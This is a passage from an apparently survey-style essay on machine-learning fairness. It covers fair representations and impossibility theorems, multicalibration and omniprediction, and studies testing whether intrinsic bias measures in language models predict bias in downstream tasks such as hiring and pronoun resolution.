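*Fair Representation* (Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli, 2021) describes an equivalent test, which measures how well anyone could guess a person's group from the code. If $d$ is 0.1, the best possible guesser is right 55% of the time, averaged over the two groups, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

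Many researchers have built on this approach. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) reported fair predictions on new tasks. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) describes a method that trains an adversary to recover people's sensitive attributes from the codes, then uses a statistical test to put an upper limit on the parity gap of any later classifier. The limit holds with high probability, though it was noticeably higher than the gaps that occurred. Such a test applies only to the population the data came from.

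### When the population changes

Suppose at design time both groups split 50/50 over two codes, so $d=0$ and demographic parity is certain. An employer then adopts the representation, but its applicants from group A split 80/20 and those from group B 30/70. If it accepts everyone with the first code, it selects 80% of A and 30% of B, a gap of 50 percentage points. The employer need not be prejudiced, since the first code may indicate relevant experience.

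Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) that this kind of failure is possible for any classifier that accepts some people and rejects others. However people are divided into two groups, there is some population in which the classifier violates demographic parity as badly as possible.

The proof applies to any classifier that accepts some people and rejects others. If it treats everyone in one group alike, someone in the other group must get the opposite decision. If it accepts some people and rejects others in both groups, we can pick an accepted person from one and a rejected person from the other. Either way, we have an accepted person from one group and a rejected person from the other. In a population where half the people are just like the first person and half are just like the second, the classifier accepts all of one group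 and none of the other. A useful classifier can't accept everyone or reject everyone, so any representation that allows a useful decision also allows one that is unfair for some population.

This refutes a guarantee for every population, but no employer will receive applications from copies of two hand-picked people. Smaller changes do less damage. If group A's distribution over the codes moves by a total variation distance of $\delta_A$ and group B's by $\delta_B$, the triangle inequality limits the new parity gap to

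$$d + \delta_A + \delta_B$$

In the example, $d$ is zero, group A moves by 30 points and group B by 20, which gives exactly the gap of 50. A provider could therefore offer a guarantee if it knew how far future populations would differ from its own, but it rarely knows this. Lechner and colleagues note that applicants vary between universities, between programmes and from year to year. An employer is better placed because it can encode its own applicants and compare the groups before it knows who will be good at the job.

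### When the outcome changes

If the population stays fixed, demographic parity still holds when the outcome being predicted changes, because its definition does not mention the outcome. Equalized odds may not hold after such a change. Shen and colleagues point out that a representation can hide group membership perfectly and still allow the largest possible violation of equalized odds.

Suppose half of each group is qualified. The first code goes to qualified people in A and unqualified people in B, and the second code goes to everyone else. Both groups split 50/50 over the codes, so you can't infer a person's group from their code alone. But an employer that selects everyone with the first code accepts all the qualified people and none of the unqualified people in A, and does the reverse in B. If you know that a person is qualified, their code tells you exactly which group they belong to.

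How much this matters depends on who uses the representation. Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of decision-maker:

- A malicious one wants to harm a group. To protect against it, every classifier that the representation allows must be fair.
- An accuracy-driven one wants the most accurate predictions and ignores fairness. Here it is enough that the most accurate classifiers are fair.
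- A fairness-driven one looks for a rule that is both fair and reasonably accurate, so the representation only has to allow such a rule.

Zemel and colleagues wanted protection against malicious users, and Lechner and colleagues use the same standard in their main theorem. They prove that if two different tasks share one population and the groups' base rates differ in at least one task, no representation can guarantee equalized odds on both tasks against a malicious user while also allowing perfect predictions on both.

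For example, suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B would make good engineers, while half of each group would make good managers. Within each group, the two talents are unrelated. A representation that supports perfect predictions of both lets a malicious employer hire managers by their engineering talent. The employer would then select 60% of the good managers in A but only 30% of those in B. To prevent such misuse in general, the perfect classifier for each task must satisfy equalized odds when used for the other task. This implies that the groups' base rates are equal in both tasks.

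The theorem as stated does not hold in one case, when one task is the exact reverse of the other, such as predicting who will repay a loan and predicting who will default. A perfect predictor of repayment that is used to predict default is wrong about everybody in both groups, so the groups' error rates are equal.

A more important limit on the theorem is that most employers looking for managers want good managers. An employer who cares about accuracy would use the perfect predictor of management talent, which makes no errors and therefore satisfies equalized odds. The same representation that fails against a malicious user is therefore safe with an honest one. But perfect prediction is unrealistic, and an honest employer's classifier may make more errors in one group than in another. Lechner and colleagues leave the trade-off between approximate accuracy and approximate fairness to later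 research.

Even for a single task, it can be impossible to guarantee that every classifier built on a representation will be fair. Lechner and colleagues show this for predictive parity, which requires selected people from each group to be equally likely to be qualified. A user can accept everyone no matter how the representation has been cleaned, and if 60% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, accepting everyone violates predictive parity.

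### Approximate guarantees

Shen and colleagues allowed for imperfect representations but assumed that the population does not change. They call a representation $\alpha$-fair if the total variation distance between the two groups' codes is at most $\alpha$. They call it $\beta$-discriminative for a task if the distance between the codes of qualified and unqualified people is at least $1-\beta$. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both small, the codes reveal little about a person's group and a lot about whether the person is qualified.

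If both are zero, each code belongs only to qualified people or only to unqualified people, and the two groups have the same mix of codes. Qualified people in A must then have the same mix of codes as qualified people in B. Any classifier treats them alike on average, even a malicious one. For values above zero, Shen and colleagues proved that

$$\text{unfairness} \le C \max(\alpha, \beta)$$

where $C$ depends on the base rates, the relative sizes of the groups and the measure of unfairness. The result covers seven measures, including gaps in selection rates, gaps in true and false positive rates, and versions of calibration. Exact bounds come from solving a small optimisation problem.

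This result is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can both be zero only when base rates are equal. If base rates differ, any classifier that uses codes with the same distribution in both groups must select the groups at equal rates, and so must make mistakes. The guarantee is therefore weakest when base rates are furthest apart, which is also when the fairness definitions conflict most.

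A provider that does not know the task cannot calculate $\beta$. Shen and colleagues suggest training the representation to keep as much general information as possible, for instance by reconstructing the original data, while penalising differences between the groups' codes. In their experiments on tables, images and faces, predictions became fairer on tasks that were not used in training, and all the calculated bounds held.

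The bounds are of little use for a task that the representation predicts badly. Shen and colleagues consider this less of a problem because people are unlikely to deploy inaccurate predictions. That seems optimistic, given the unreliable resume rankings that Castleman and colleagues found.

Knowing the task makes it possible to remove less information. Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, measured the dependence between data $X$ and a sensitive attribute $G$ by the highest correlation $\rho(X, G)$ that any function of one can have with any function of the other. For every function $u$ of the data,

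$$\rho(u(X), G) \le \rho(X, G)$$

A prediction is one such function, so data can contain a great deal of information about gender that a particular prediction barely uses. For example, an applicant's hobbies might reveal gender without affecting a prediction of how well the applicant will program. Making the whole data set independent of gender would remove that information too, and could also remove useful information.

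Sohn and colleagues instead changed the data so that predictions of one chosen outcome depend less on the sensitive attribute. They proved that other people's models, trained on the changed data to predict the same outcome, also become fairer if the improvement in the designer's own model is large enough to outweigh several terms, including the inaccuracy of both models. In a simulation with three kinds of later model, their method gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than two methods designed without regard to the task.

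Their proof assumes that the designer's class of models includes the user's, and that new data come from the same population and go through the same transformation. Only the user's choice of algorithm is unknown. This guarantee is useful to a hospital that shares records for one stated purpose, but not to the provider of a model with thousands of purposes.

### Removing one feature

A provider that cannot make a whole representation fair might try to remove a single suspicious feature. "Ban the box" policies took a similar approach by stopping employers from using criminal history in hiring. Lechner and colleagues proved that how removing a feature affects fairness can depend on which other features remain.

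A small case of their construction has twelve applicants in two groups, each with three qualified and three unqualified people. One person in each of these four categories holds a certificate, so the certificate alone does not help predict either group or ability. The employer aims for accuracy and accepts people who are more likely than not to be qualified, given the features it can see.

Suppose the other features identify every applicant's ability, except for three applicants who look the same on those features. Two are qualified members of A without the certificate, and the third is an unqualified member of B who has it. An employer who sees which applicants have the certificate can tell the third from the other two and makes no mistakes. If that feature is removed, the employer accepts all three because two of them are qualified. The false positive rate is then one in three for B and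 still zero for A, so removing the feature has created a gap.

Now suppose a second trio also look alike, with two qualified members of B and one unqualified member of A, none of whom has the certificate. When the employer can see the certificate, it rejects the unqualified person in the first trio but accepts the one in the second, so the false positive rate is one in three for A and zero for B. Here, removing the certificate makes the two rates equal, but only by making the decisions less accurate, because the employer now also accepts the unqualified member of B.

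For the other two kinds of decision-maker, the direction of the effect is clear. An extra feature gives a malicious user more ways to discriminate and a fairness-driven user more ways to find a fair rule. A provider that removes information to restrain malicious users may therefore make it harder for fairness-driven users to be fair.

Features that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous together. Lechner and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no features, each split evenly within both groups. In group A the two features always match, and in group B they always differ. Neither feature alone reveals anything about a person's group, but together they identify it with certainty, so checking a representation one feature at a time would miss the problem.

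### When only the decision rule is unknown

More can be proved if the designer knows the population and the outcome, and only the later decision is unknown. For example, a hospital may want to predict a patient's risk of a serious medical event without knowing every decision that will depend on the prediction. Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025), in *Panprediction*, note that a doctor in intensive care, who has to act quickly, and an actuary, who wants precise probabilities, measure errors differently. The doctor and the actuary may also care about different groups of patients.

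True probabilities would serve them all. Suppose wrongly accepting someone costs $c_0$ and wrongly rejecting someone costs $c_1$. If a person is qualified with probability $p$, accepting them has an expected cost of $(1-p)c_0$ and rejecting them $p\,c_1$. The cheaper choice is to accept whenever

$$p > \frac{c_0}{c_0 + c_1}$$

If wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrongful acceptance is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.75. The user can change the threshold without retraining anything. In general, no one can learn everyone's true probability from a limited amount of data.

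Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, showed that a weaker property is enough for many purposes. This property, multicalibration, comes from earlier research on fairness by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. Ordinary calibration allows errors in different groups to cancel out. Suppose 100 people get a score of 0.5, half of them from each group, and 50 of the 100 turn out to be qualified. The score is calibrated overall, even if 40 of the 50 people from A are qualified and only 10 of the 50 from B. Multicalibration requires scores to be right on average within every set in a large, possibly overlapping collection. Write $c(X)=1$ if a person belongs to a given set and 0 otherwise. A predictor $f$ is multicalibrated up to an error $\alpha$ if, for every set in the collection,

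$$\sum_v \Big| E\big[(Y - v)\, c(X)\, \mathbf{1}\{f(X)=v\}\big] \Big| \le \alpha$$

where $v$ runs over the scores that the predictor gives. The collection may include sets such as women over 50 or people whom some simple rule would accept.

Gopalan and colleagues call a predictor an omnipredictor if later users can adapt it to any loss function in a broad family. A loss function measures how bad each decision is for each outcome. The adapted rule must do nearly as well as the best rule in some comparison class, even one trained for that particular loss. They proved that multicalibration with respect to the comparison class is enough to guarantee this for all convex loss functions that meet a mild smoothness condition. It may not be enough for losses that aren't convex.

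Balakrishnan and colleagues present the reasoning behind such results in a simple form. Imagine a simulated world in which outcomes occur with exactly the predicted probabilities. Let $\ell(k)$ be the average real loss of the adapted rule $k$, and $\tilde{\ell}(k)$ its average loss in the simulated world. Write the same for a competing rule $h$. Then

$$\ell(k) \approx \tilde{\ell}(k) \le \tilde{\ell}(h) \approx \ell(h)$$

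The first step follows from calibration. The inequality holds because $k$ is the best possible rule in the simulated world. The last step holds if the predictions are right on average among the people whom $h$ treats alike.

Balakrishnan and colleagues' method needs a modest amount of data, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups and competing rules. Covering a million groups therefore takes about twice as much data as covering a thousand, other things being equal. But the permitted error is larger for smaller groups. It is proportional to one over the square root of a group's share of the population, so the guarantee for a group that makes up 1% is ten times looser than the one for the whole population.

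### Adding a fairness requirement afterwards

Minimizing a loss function does not by itself ensure demographic parity or equalized odds. A parity requirement makes each person's decision depend on everyone else's, so a user can no longer decide from one score at a time. Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues (2022) proved in *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* that later users can still choose both the loss and the fairness requirement, as long as the designer knows which groups the requirement will involve. The predictor must meet its accuracy conditions within each of those groups. The later user then solves the problem in the simulated world, which requires the scores and groups of a sample of people from the population but not their outcomes.

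To see how this works, take a predictor that gives scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and is calibrated within two groups of 100 applicants. In group A, 40 people score 0.8, 40 score 0.6 and 20 score 0.2. The expected number of qualified people is $32+24+4=60$. In group B, 10 people score 0.8, 10 score 0.6 and 80 score 0.2, which gives $8+6+16=30$. Employers can now adapt the same scores to different requirements:

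| Requirement chosen later | Selected (A / B) | False positive rate (A / B) | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | 80 / 20 | 60% / 9% | 50 |
| Lowest cost, if wrongful acceptances cost three times as much | 40 / 10 | 20% / 3% | 60 |
| Fewest errors with equal selection rates | 40 / 40 | 20% / 31% | 70 |
| Fewest errors with equal false positive rates | 40 / 30 | 20% / 20% | 64 |

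In the last row, the employer accepts everyone in A with a score of 0.8. About 8 of these 40 people are unqualified, which is 20% of the 40 unqualified people in A. From group B, the employer accepts everyone with a score of 0.8 or 0.6, and draws lots to accept 10 of the 80 people with a score of 0.2. It therefore accepts about $2+4+8=14$ of the 70 unqualified people in B, which is also 20%. The employer can work all this out before anyone starts the job. Equal selection rates allow several equally good solutions, and the table shows one of them.

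Real people belong to several groups at once. With 20 overlapping groups there could be about a million combinations, each needing its own threshold. Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, proved that one number per group is enough. For equal false positive rates, the best rule normally accepts a person if

$$f(x) > \frac{1+s(x)}{2+s(x)}, \quad s(x) = \sum_g \lambda_g\,(g(x) - \beta_g)$$

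Here $g(x)$ is 1 if the person belongs to group $g$ and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_g$ is that group's share of all unqualified people. The number $\lambda_g$ sets how far the rule shifts the threshold to meet the requirement for that group. If every $\lambda_g$ is zero, the threshold is 0.5.

In an experiment on Pennsylvania census data with groups defined by gender and race, the method kept differences in false positive rates, weighted by group size, within 0.01. The resulting classifier was wrong about 20% of the time. The method used an ordinary predictor with no guarantee of multicalibration, so it may still work when the theory's assumptions are not fully met.

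Globus-Harris and colleagues conclude that a designer who wants later decisions to have equal error rates should not necessarily train for equal error rates. If predictions are accurate within each group, later users can still tighten, relax or replace the fairness requirement. Zemel and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite, a cleaned representation that protects people from a vendor who can't be trusted. A multicalibrated predictor gives a well-meaning user the information needed to be fair, but it also gives a malicious user the same information.

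The later user must also know which group each person belongs to and be allowed to use that information. Globus-Harris and colleagues mention that US consumer lenders may not consider race directly when making a loan decision, though they may use demographic information to design and audit the system. Such a lender could not lawfully apply a different threshold to each racial group.

Changes in the population do less damage here than they did with the cleaned representation, provided each score keeps its meaning within each group. An employer with a different mix of applicants can count how many people have each score and calculate new thresholds. But the method fails if the scores lose their meaning. Suppose only half of the people in A with a score of 0.8 are qualified at a new employer. The rule in the table's last row then has a false positive rate of 38% for A (20 of 52 unqualified people)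 and still 20% for B. The employer could not detect this from the scores. It would have to follow up the people it hired, and even then it would learn little about those it had rejected.

### From predictors to language models

A language model can sometimes be the predictor in these theorems. If a bank asks one for the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, the bank can check the model's probabilities within each group against its own repayment records and correct any errors in the probabilities. A provider could do the same in advance for outcomes on which it has data, but it has no records of who succeeds at jobs its future customers have not yet advertised.

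Pre-training supplies an outcome for every prediction, namely the next token in the text. The main difficulty is that calibration to the next token means reproducing what people wrote. A model perfectly calibrated to a corpus in which the German word for "engineer" is nearly always masculine would reproduce that imbalance. When the English source sentence leaves the engineer's gender open, no further fact could show the imbalance to be wrong. A lesser difficulty is that the next token has many possible values instead of two. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) still states its omniprediction result for yes-or-no outcomes, but *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) extends omniprediction to outcomes with more values.

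The guarantee for cleaned representations is even harder to transfer to language models, because it requires that the vendor see only the codes. A deployer writes prompts in ordinary text and may fine-tune the model's weights, and either can bring back the information the provider removed.

Anthis and colleagues informally extend the impossibility results to language models, but the results fit these models only loosely. The theorem on changing populations concerns a classifier that makes the same decision about a person wherever they apply. A language model's decision can change with the job and the applicants if the prompt describes them.

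A classifier's performance on a population built to defeat it also does not show how it performs in actual use. These theorems show that fairness cannot be guaranteed for every use, but they neither prove nor rule out an average improvement across uses.

For a task such as drafting email, a developer could create an outcome to predict by asking users whether each draft was helpful. The developer could then use a predictor calibrated within each group to identify who was likely to get worse help, but this would not improve the drafts. The ratings could also be misleading, since people who expect poor service may give a mediocre draft a high score.

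## Does bias in a general model predict bias in an application?

The theorems don't show how often bias in a general model carries over into the products built on it, so researchers have tried to measure this. They score models on a test of intrinsic bias and on their behaviour in some task, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise together along a straight line, 0 means they have no straight-line relationship, and a negative value means one tends to fall as the other rises.

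The results seem to conflict, partly because the studies correlate different things. Some test whether the occupations a single model stereotypes most in the general test are also the ones it stereotypes most in the task. Others compare several models to see whether the least biased in the general test is also the least biased in the task. A company choosing a model needs the comparison across models, but the highest correlations come from studies of a single model.

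### How tests of intrinsic bias work

The oldest of these tests borrows from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people respond to pairs of concepts, and psychologists read a faster response as a sign that two concepts are close together in the person's mind, as Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) explain in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses the similarity of word embeddings instead of reaction times. For a word $w$, a set $M$ of male words and a set $F$ of female words, it calculates

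$$s(w) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\cos(w, m) - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\cos(w, f)$$

The cosine is larger when two embeddings point in more similar directions, so a positive $s(w)$ means the word lies closer to the male words. WEAT then compares the average of $s$ for two groups of words, such as words about careers and words about family life.

WEAT suits older systems, which gave each word one fixed embedding. In a current model, a word's embedding changes with the sentence, and many providers don't let outsiders see it. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet instead use the probabilities that a model assigns to text. One CrowS-Pairs item consists of the sentence "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics" and a copy with "mansions" in place of "trailer parks". For each sentence, the tester adds up the log-probabilities of the words that the two share. If the total is higher for the sentence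 about trailer parks, the result counts as stereotypical. An unbiased model should give stereotypical results for about half of all pairs. StereoSet compares possible completions, such as "soft", "determined" and "fish" for "Girls tend to be more ____ than boys". The nonsensical option helps to identify models that can't distinguish meaningful sentences from nonsense.

Other tests need only a prompt. In one, the tester gives a chatbot a list of words such as "home", "career" and "science" and asks it to match each with "Julia" or "Ben". Abramski and colleagues cite evidence that such tests predict behaviour better than tests on embeddings do.

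Prompting also makes intrinsic and extrinsic bias harder to tell apart. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. A tester can read off the probability that a male or a female word follows "Sailor is", which looks like an intrinsic test. The tester can also generate many completions and count those words, which looks like a task. With enough completions, both methods give the same number.

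### Early findings of weak correlation

The first large comparison, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020), tested whether WEAT scores correlated with gaps in true positive rates and precision. It covered coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to) and hate speech detection, in English and Spanish. Positive correlations appeared only in very restricted settings, and many cases showed no correlation or a negative one.

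In 2022, Cao and colleagues tested 19 models, mostly variants of the early language models BERT and GPT-2, and again found that intrinsic scores poorly predicted bias after fine-tuning. The same year, Delobelle and colleagues found that the intrinsic measures also correlated poorly with each other, and that the measures' results depended on which sentence templates and words the tester chose.

One explanation is that the two measurements often concerned different things. Cao and colleagues, for example, measured stereotypes in the general model with StereoSet's sentences, but measured them in generated text with an automatic classifier and a different set of prompts. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the 2020 comparison with WEAT word lists taken from the application tests. WEAT scores now had a moderate to high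 correlation with bias in coreference resolution, but still little or none with bias in hate speech detection. Even in coreference resolution, a WEAT score of zero did not mean an unbiased application, since a performance gap of about 0.1 remained on a scale from 0 to 1.

Matching the measurements too closely creates the opposite problem. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with several measures of bias in a task when both used the same dataset. When the intrinsic measure used a different dataset, it accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in the task's measured bias (a squared correlation of 0.025).

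Fine-tuning could also explain the weak results, because associations in the task's training data can overwrite those from pre-training, whereas a prompt cannot. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes mixed findings that roughly fit this explanation, with weak correlations in some fine-tuning studies and stronger ones under prompting and in summarisation.

The summarisation work shows that fine-tuning does not always erase an association. In 2023, Ladhak and colleagues tested whether models completed "[name] is a citizen of" with the country that the name suggests. They then examined versions of the models fine-tuned to summarise text. If they put the name Naoki Tsukahara into the biography of someone from France, a biased summary would say that Tsukahara was from Japan. The test and the summarisation error involve the same link between a name and a country, which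 may be why the test results were informative about the errors.

### Bias before and after prompting

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the mismatch by using the same measure at both stages. They tested Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion weights), Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B on WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences. Each sentence contains two occupations and a pronoun, as in "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The pronoun is male in half the sentences and female in the rest. Sivakumar and colleagues treated half of the 3,160 sentences as ambiguous, because the grammar lets the pronoun refer to either person.

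For the intrinsic measurement, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two occupations when it continued the text. For the prompted one, they turned each sentence into a multiple-choice question about the pronoun. At both stages, the bias for an occupation $o$ was

$$b_o = P(\text{model picks } o \mid \text{male pronoun}) - P(\text{model picks } o \mid \text{female pronoun})$$

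A positive $b_o$ means the model links the occupation with men. The model's aggregate bias is the average absolute value of $b_o$ over 40 occupations. The correlation is between one model's values of $b_o$ before and after prompting.

| Model | Aggregate bias before prompting | With a plain question | With three worked examples | Correlation (three examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 21.96 | 9.88 | 11.18 | 0.94 |
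| Falcon 40B | 29.46 | 28.23 | 27.07 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.06 | – | 29.15 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.87 | 27.79 | 25.72 | 0.97 |

The bias figures are in percentage points. The table omits a bias figure for Mistral because the paper prints the same plain-question results for Mistral and Llama 3 8B, presumably by mistake. Every correlation was at least 0.94, including those for plain questions.

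This is strong evidence that the pattern of stereotypes persists, but weak evidence of how strong they remain. Suppose a model's biases for four occupations are 40, 20, −20 and −40 points before prompting, and 10, 5, −5 and −10 afterwards. The correlation is 1, but the aggregate bias has fallen from 30 to 7.5. Similarly, a plain question more than halved Llama 3 70B's aggregate bias, from 21.96 to 9.88, while the correlation was 0.94.

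The correlation can also turn negative without the model becoming fairer. Sivakumar and colleagues put reversed stereotypes in the prompt, stating for instance that all members of a typically female occupation were men. Both Llama models then tended to reverse their earlier stereotypes, which made the correlation negative. Aggregate bias fell from 27.79 to 18.05 in Llama 3 8B but rose from 9.88 to 28.96 in Llama 3 70B.

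Milder changes did not remove the pattern. Sivakumar and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B between 20 and 100 worked examples, varying whether they followed or contradicted stereotypes. The best mixture reduced the aggregate bias to 15.13, but the correlation with the original biases never fell below 0.90. When the model reasoned step by step, the correlation was 0.98 and the aggregate bias was 34.41, worse than with a plain question.

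Instruction tuning, a part of post-training, also barely changed the pattern of bias. The correlation between the versions from before and after this training was 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. Aggregate bias fell from 40.87 to 34.06 in Mistral and from 30.93 to 29.46 in Falcon. The two models date from 2023 and 2024, so the result may not hold for later models, which receive much heavier post-training.

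Sivakumar and colleagues used questions from BBQ to test Llama 3 8B on attributes other than gender. The correlations were at least 0.98 for age and socioeconomic status, 0.79 for physical appearance and 0.69 for religion, but only 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. The correlation for age is less impressive than it looks because it compares only two groups, old and not old, over five repetitions. Ten points in two tight clusters almost always fall near a straight line, so the correlation mainly shows that the same group fared worse in both measurements.

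The set-up also made agreement more likely because both stages used the same sentences. *Choose Your Lenses* found a correlation under that condition, but it vanished with other data. A multiple-choice question about a pronoun is also very different from a product. The study shows that a model's bias can keep the same direction when the form of the question changes, but it makes no claim about cause. Establishing cause would take experiments that alter the upstream bias and measure the effect downstream.

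### Picking the least biased model

In the table above, Llama 3 8B was the most biased of the four models before prompting and the second least biased with three worked examples. This could be a problem for anyone comparing models. Four models are too few to conclude much, but Lum and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of comparison directly, using nine models and tasks closer to ordinary use.

The researchers' short test compared the probabilities of male and female words after openings such as "accountant is". They call such tests "trick tests" because the scenarios are designed to provoke a bias and few users would type them. For comparison, they had the models write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given occupation, descriptions of fictional product users, and short texts for people learning English. All the tests used the same 40 occupations, half mostly male and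 half mostly female.

They scored each task in three ways. Let $p_o^m$ and $p_o^f$ be the shares of outputs about occupation $o$ that feature a man and a woman. Two of the scores are

$$\text{neutrality} = \frac{1}{40}\sum_o \left|p_o^m - p_o^f\right|, \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{40}\sum_o \left(p_o^m - p_o^f\right)$$

The stereotype score is the average difference between the share that fits the stereotype and the share that goes against it. A model that follows the stereotype for all 40 occupations, making every mechanic a man and every nurse a woman, scores 1 for neutrality (the worst value), 1 for stereotype and 0 for skew. A model that makes everybody a man scores 1 for neutrality, 0 for stereotype and 1 for skew. So even within one task, which model looks better can depend on the formula.

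None of the short-test scores correlated significantly with its counterpart in the longer tasks. Choosing the model with the best short-test score did no better than chance at finding the model with the least biased stories, descriptions or exercises. In the 2024 version of the study, the middle-sized of three Llama 2 models had the least bias on all three short tests. Across the nine combinations of longer task and score, it was the least biased twice, whereas a size picked at random would be the least biased three times on average.

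Bias results on the longer tasks were also largely uncorrelated with each other. A model that wrote balanced bedtime stories could still write biased language exercises, so replacing the short test with one realistic test would not have reliably predicted bias in other tasks.

Both results are compatible with those of Sivakumar and colleagues. Suppose one model has a bias of 40 points for mechanics and −40 for nurses in a short test, and 10 and −10 in its stories. Another has 20 and −20 in the short test, and 30 and −30 in its stories. Within each model, bias in the short test correlates perfectly with bias in the stories. But a buyer who relied on the short test would choose the second model, whose stories are three times as biased as the first model's.

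With only nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Lum and colleagues studied only gender and occupation, and they warn that nobody has validated their tasks as realistic enough to guide real decisions. Their evidence is enough to reject the short test as a substitute for measuring bias in a particular use, but it doesn't show that the test is uninformative.

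### Strong associations and nearly equal decisions

Judging an applicant differs from writing a story because the prompt usually contains evidence about the person. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether models that link certain surnames with high social status also favour people with those surnames. It compared ten Chilean surnames that earlier research had tied to Santiago's elite with ten common Chilean surnames, and used ten rare ones to check that models weren't simply reacting to unusual names.

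To measure how strongly models associate surnames with status, X had eight recent models divide 100 probability points between possible universities or types of school, given only a surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash assigned 62 more points to high-status outcomes for elite surnames than for common ones, and Claude Sonnet 5 assigned 54 more. The smallest differences were 7 points for Llama 4 Maverick and 6 for GPT-5.4 Nano.

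The models then scored 192 invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate appeared with the same evidence under an elite surname, a common surname and no name. The elite surname changed the average score by −0.01 points for Gemini and +0.05 for Claude. In five of the eight models, the effect was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, the limit X had set in advance for a negligible difference. Results for two others varied too much to tell whether the effect was negligible. Only Llama 4 Maverick, which had one of the weakest associations, showed a statistically detectable advantage for elite surnames, and it was small.

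Across the eight models, the correlation between the association and the effect on decisions was 0.20. This is weak evidence, because with eight models it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The decisions also showed almost no bias for an association to predict. The evidence better supports the finding that a model can have a very strong association and still give nearly equal scores.

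An employer could not have predicted how these models scored candidates from whether they would guess a person's status by surname. When free to decline, GPT-5.4 Mini refused every time, though it had shown a 41-point difference when it had to answer. Gemini guessed for every elite surname and declined for all the others.

The effects may be small because each candidate's profile included four kinds of relevant information, leaving the model little reason to rely on a surname. The pronoun results fit this explanation. With a plain question, Llama 3 8B had an aggregate bias of 48.69 on WinoBias's ambiguous sentences and 7.30 on those with only one correct reading. But X also removed the explicit scoring weights from some prompts, which gave the model more discretion, and still found no difference that remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The project did not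 run a planned set of robustness checks because it had exceeded its budget of a few dollars. Other languages, repeated runs or applications with less information might give different results.

### Tests of application bias that rank models differently

All these studies use some downstream measurement as the outcome to predict. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, examined whether such measurements agree with each other. They rebuilt ten tests of model behavior involving gender and occupation, and gave them to the same ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. The tasks ranged from describing fictional people to choosing between two equally good job candidates.

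Eight of the tests detected bias. The other two, including BBQ, detected almost none because the models nearly always gave a neutral answer. BBQ can still detect bias in weaker models, but a good score no longer distinguishes between leading models.

To compare the rankings, Guey and colleagues used Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if all the tests rank the models identically and close to 0 if their rankings cancel out. For $m$ tests and $n$ models without ties,

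$$W = \frac{12}{m^2(n^3-n)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R_i - \bar{R}\right)^2$$

where $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks and $\bar{R}$ is the average of these sums. Random rankings by eight tests give a $W$ of about 0.12 on average. The real rankings gave 0.07, so there was no sign of agreement.

Three of the models show what this means for a buyer. Positive scores lean towards men or male stereotypes, and negative ones towards women.

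| Model | Descriptions of fictional people | Pronouns (WinoBias) | Forced hiring choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +0.16 | +0.11 | −0.62 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.56 | +0.18 | −0.83 |
| Mistral Large | +0.75 | +0.83 | 0.00 |

Mistral Large had the most stereotyped descriptions and pronoun choices of the ten models, but was the most even-handed in hiring. GPT-5.2 had the least stereotyped descriptions but strongly favoured women in hiring. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make any hiring choice from names alone, so it could not be ranked on hiring, though refusing may be the right behaviour.

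Noise accounts for some of the disagreement. The tests had only 12 to 40 items each, and Guey and colleagues checked how well a model's score on half of a test's items predicted its score on the rest. The best of these reliabilities, for WinoBias, was 0.57, and the one for the fictional descriptions was 0.39. Unreliable measurements weaken any correlation between them, roughly according to

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

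Even if both tests measured the same bias, the expected correlation between their scores would be only about 0.47. The same problem limits how well an upstream test can predict either score.

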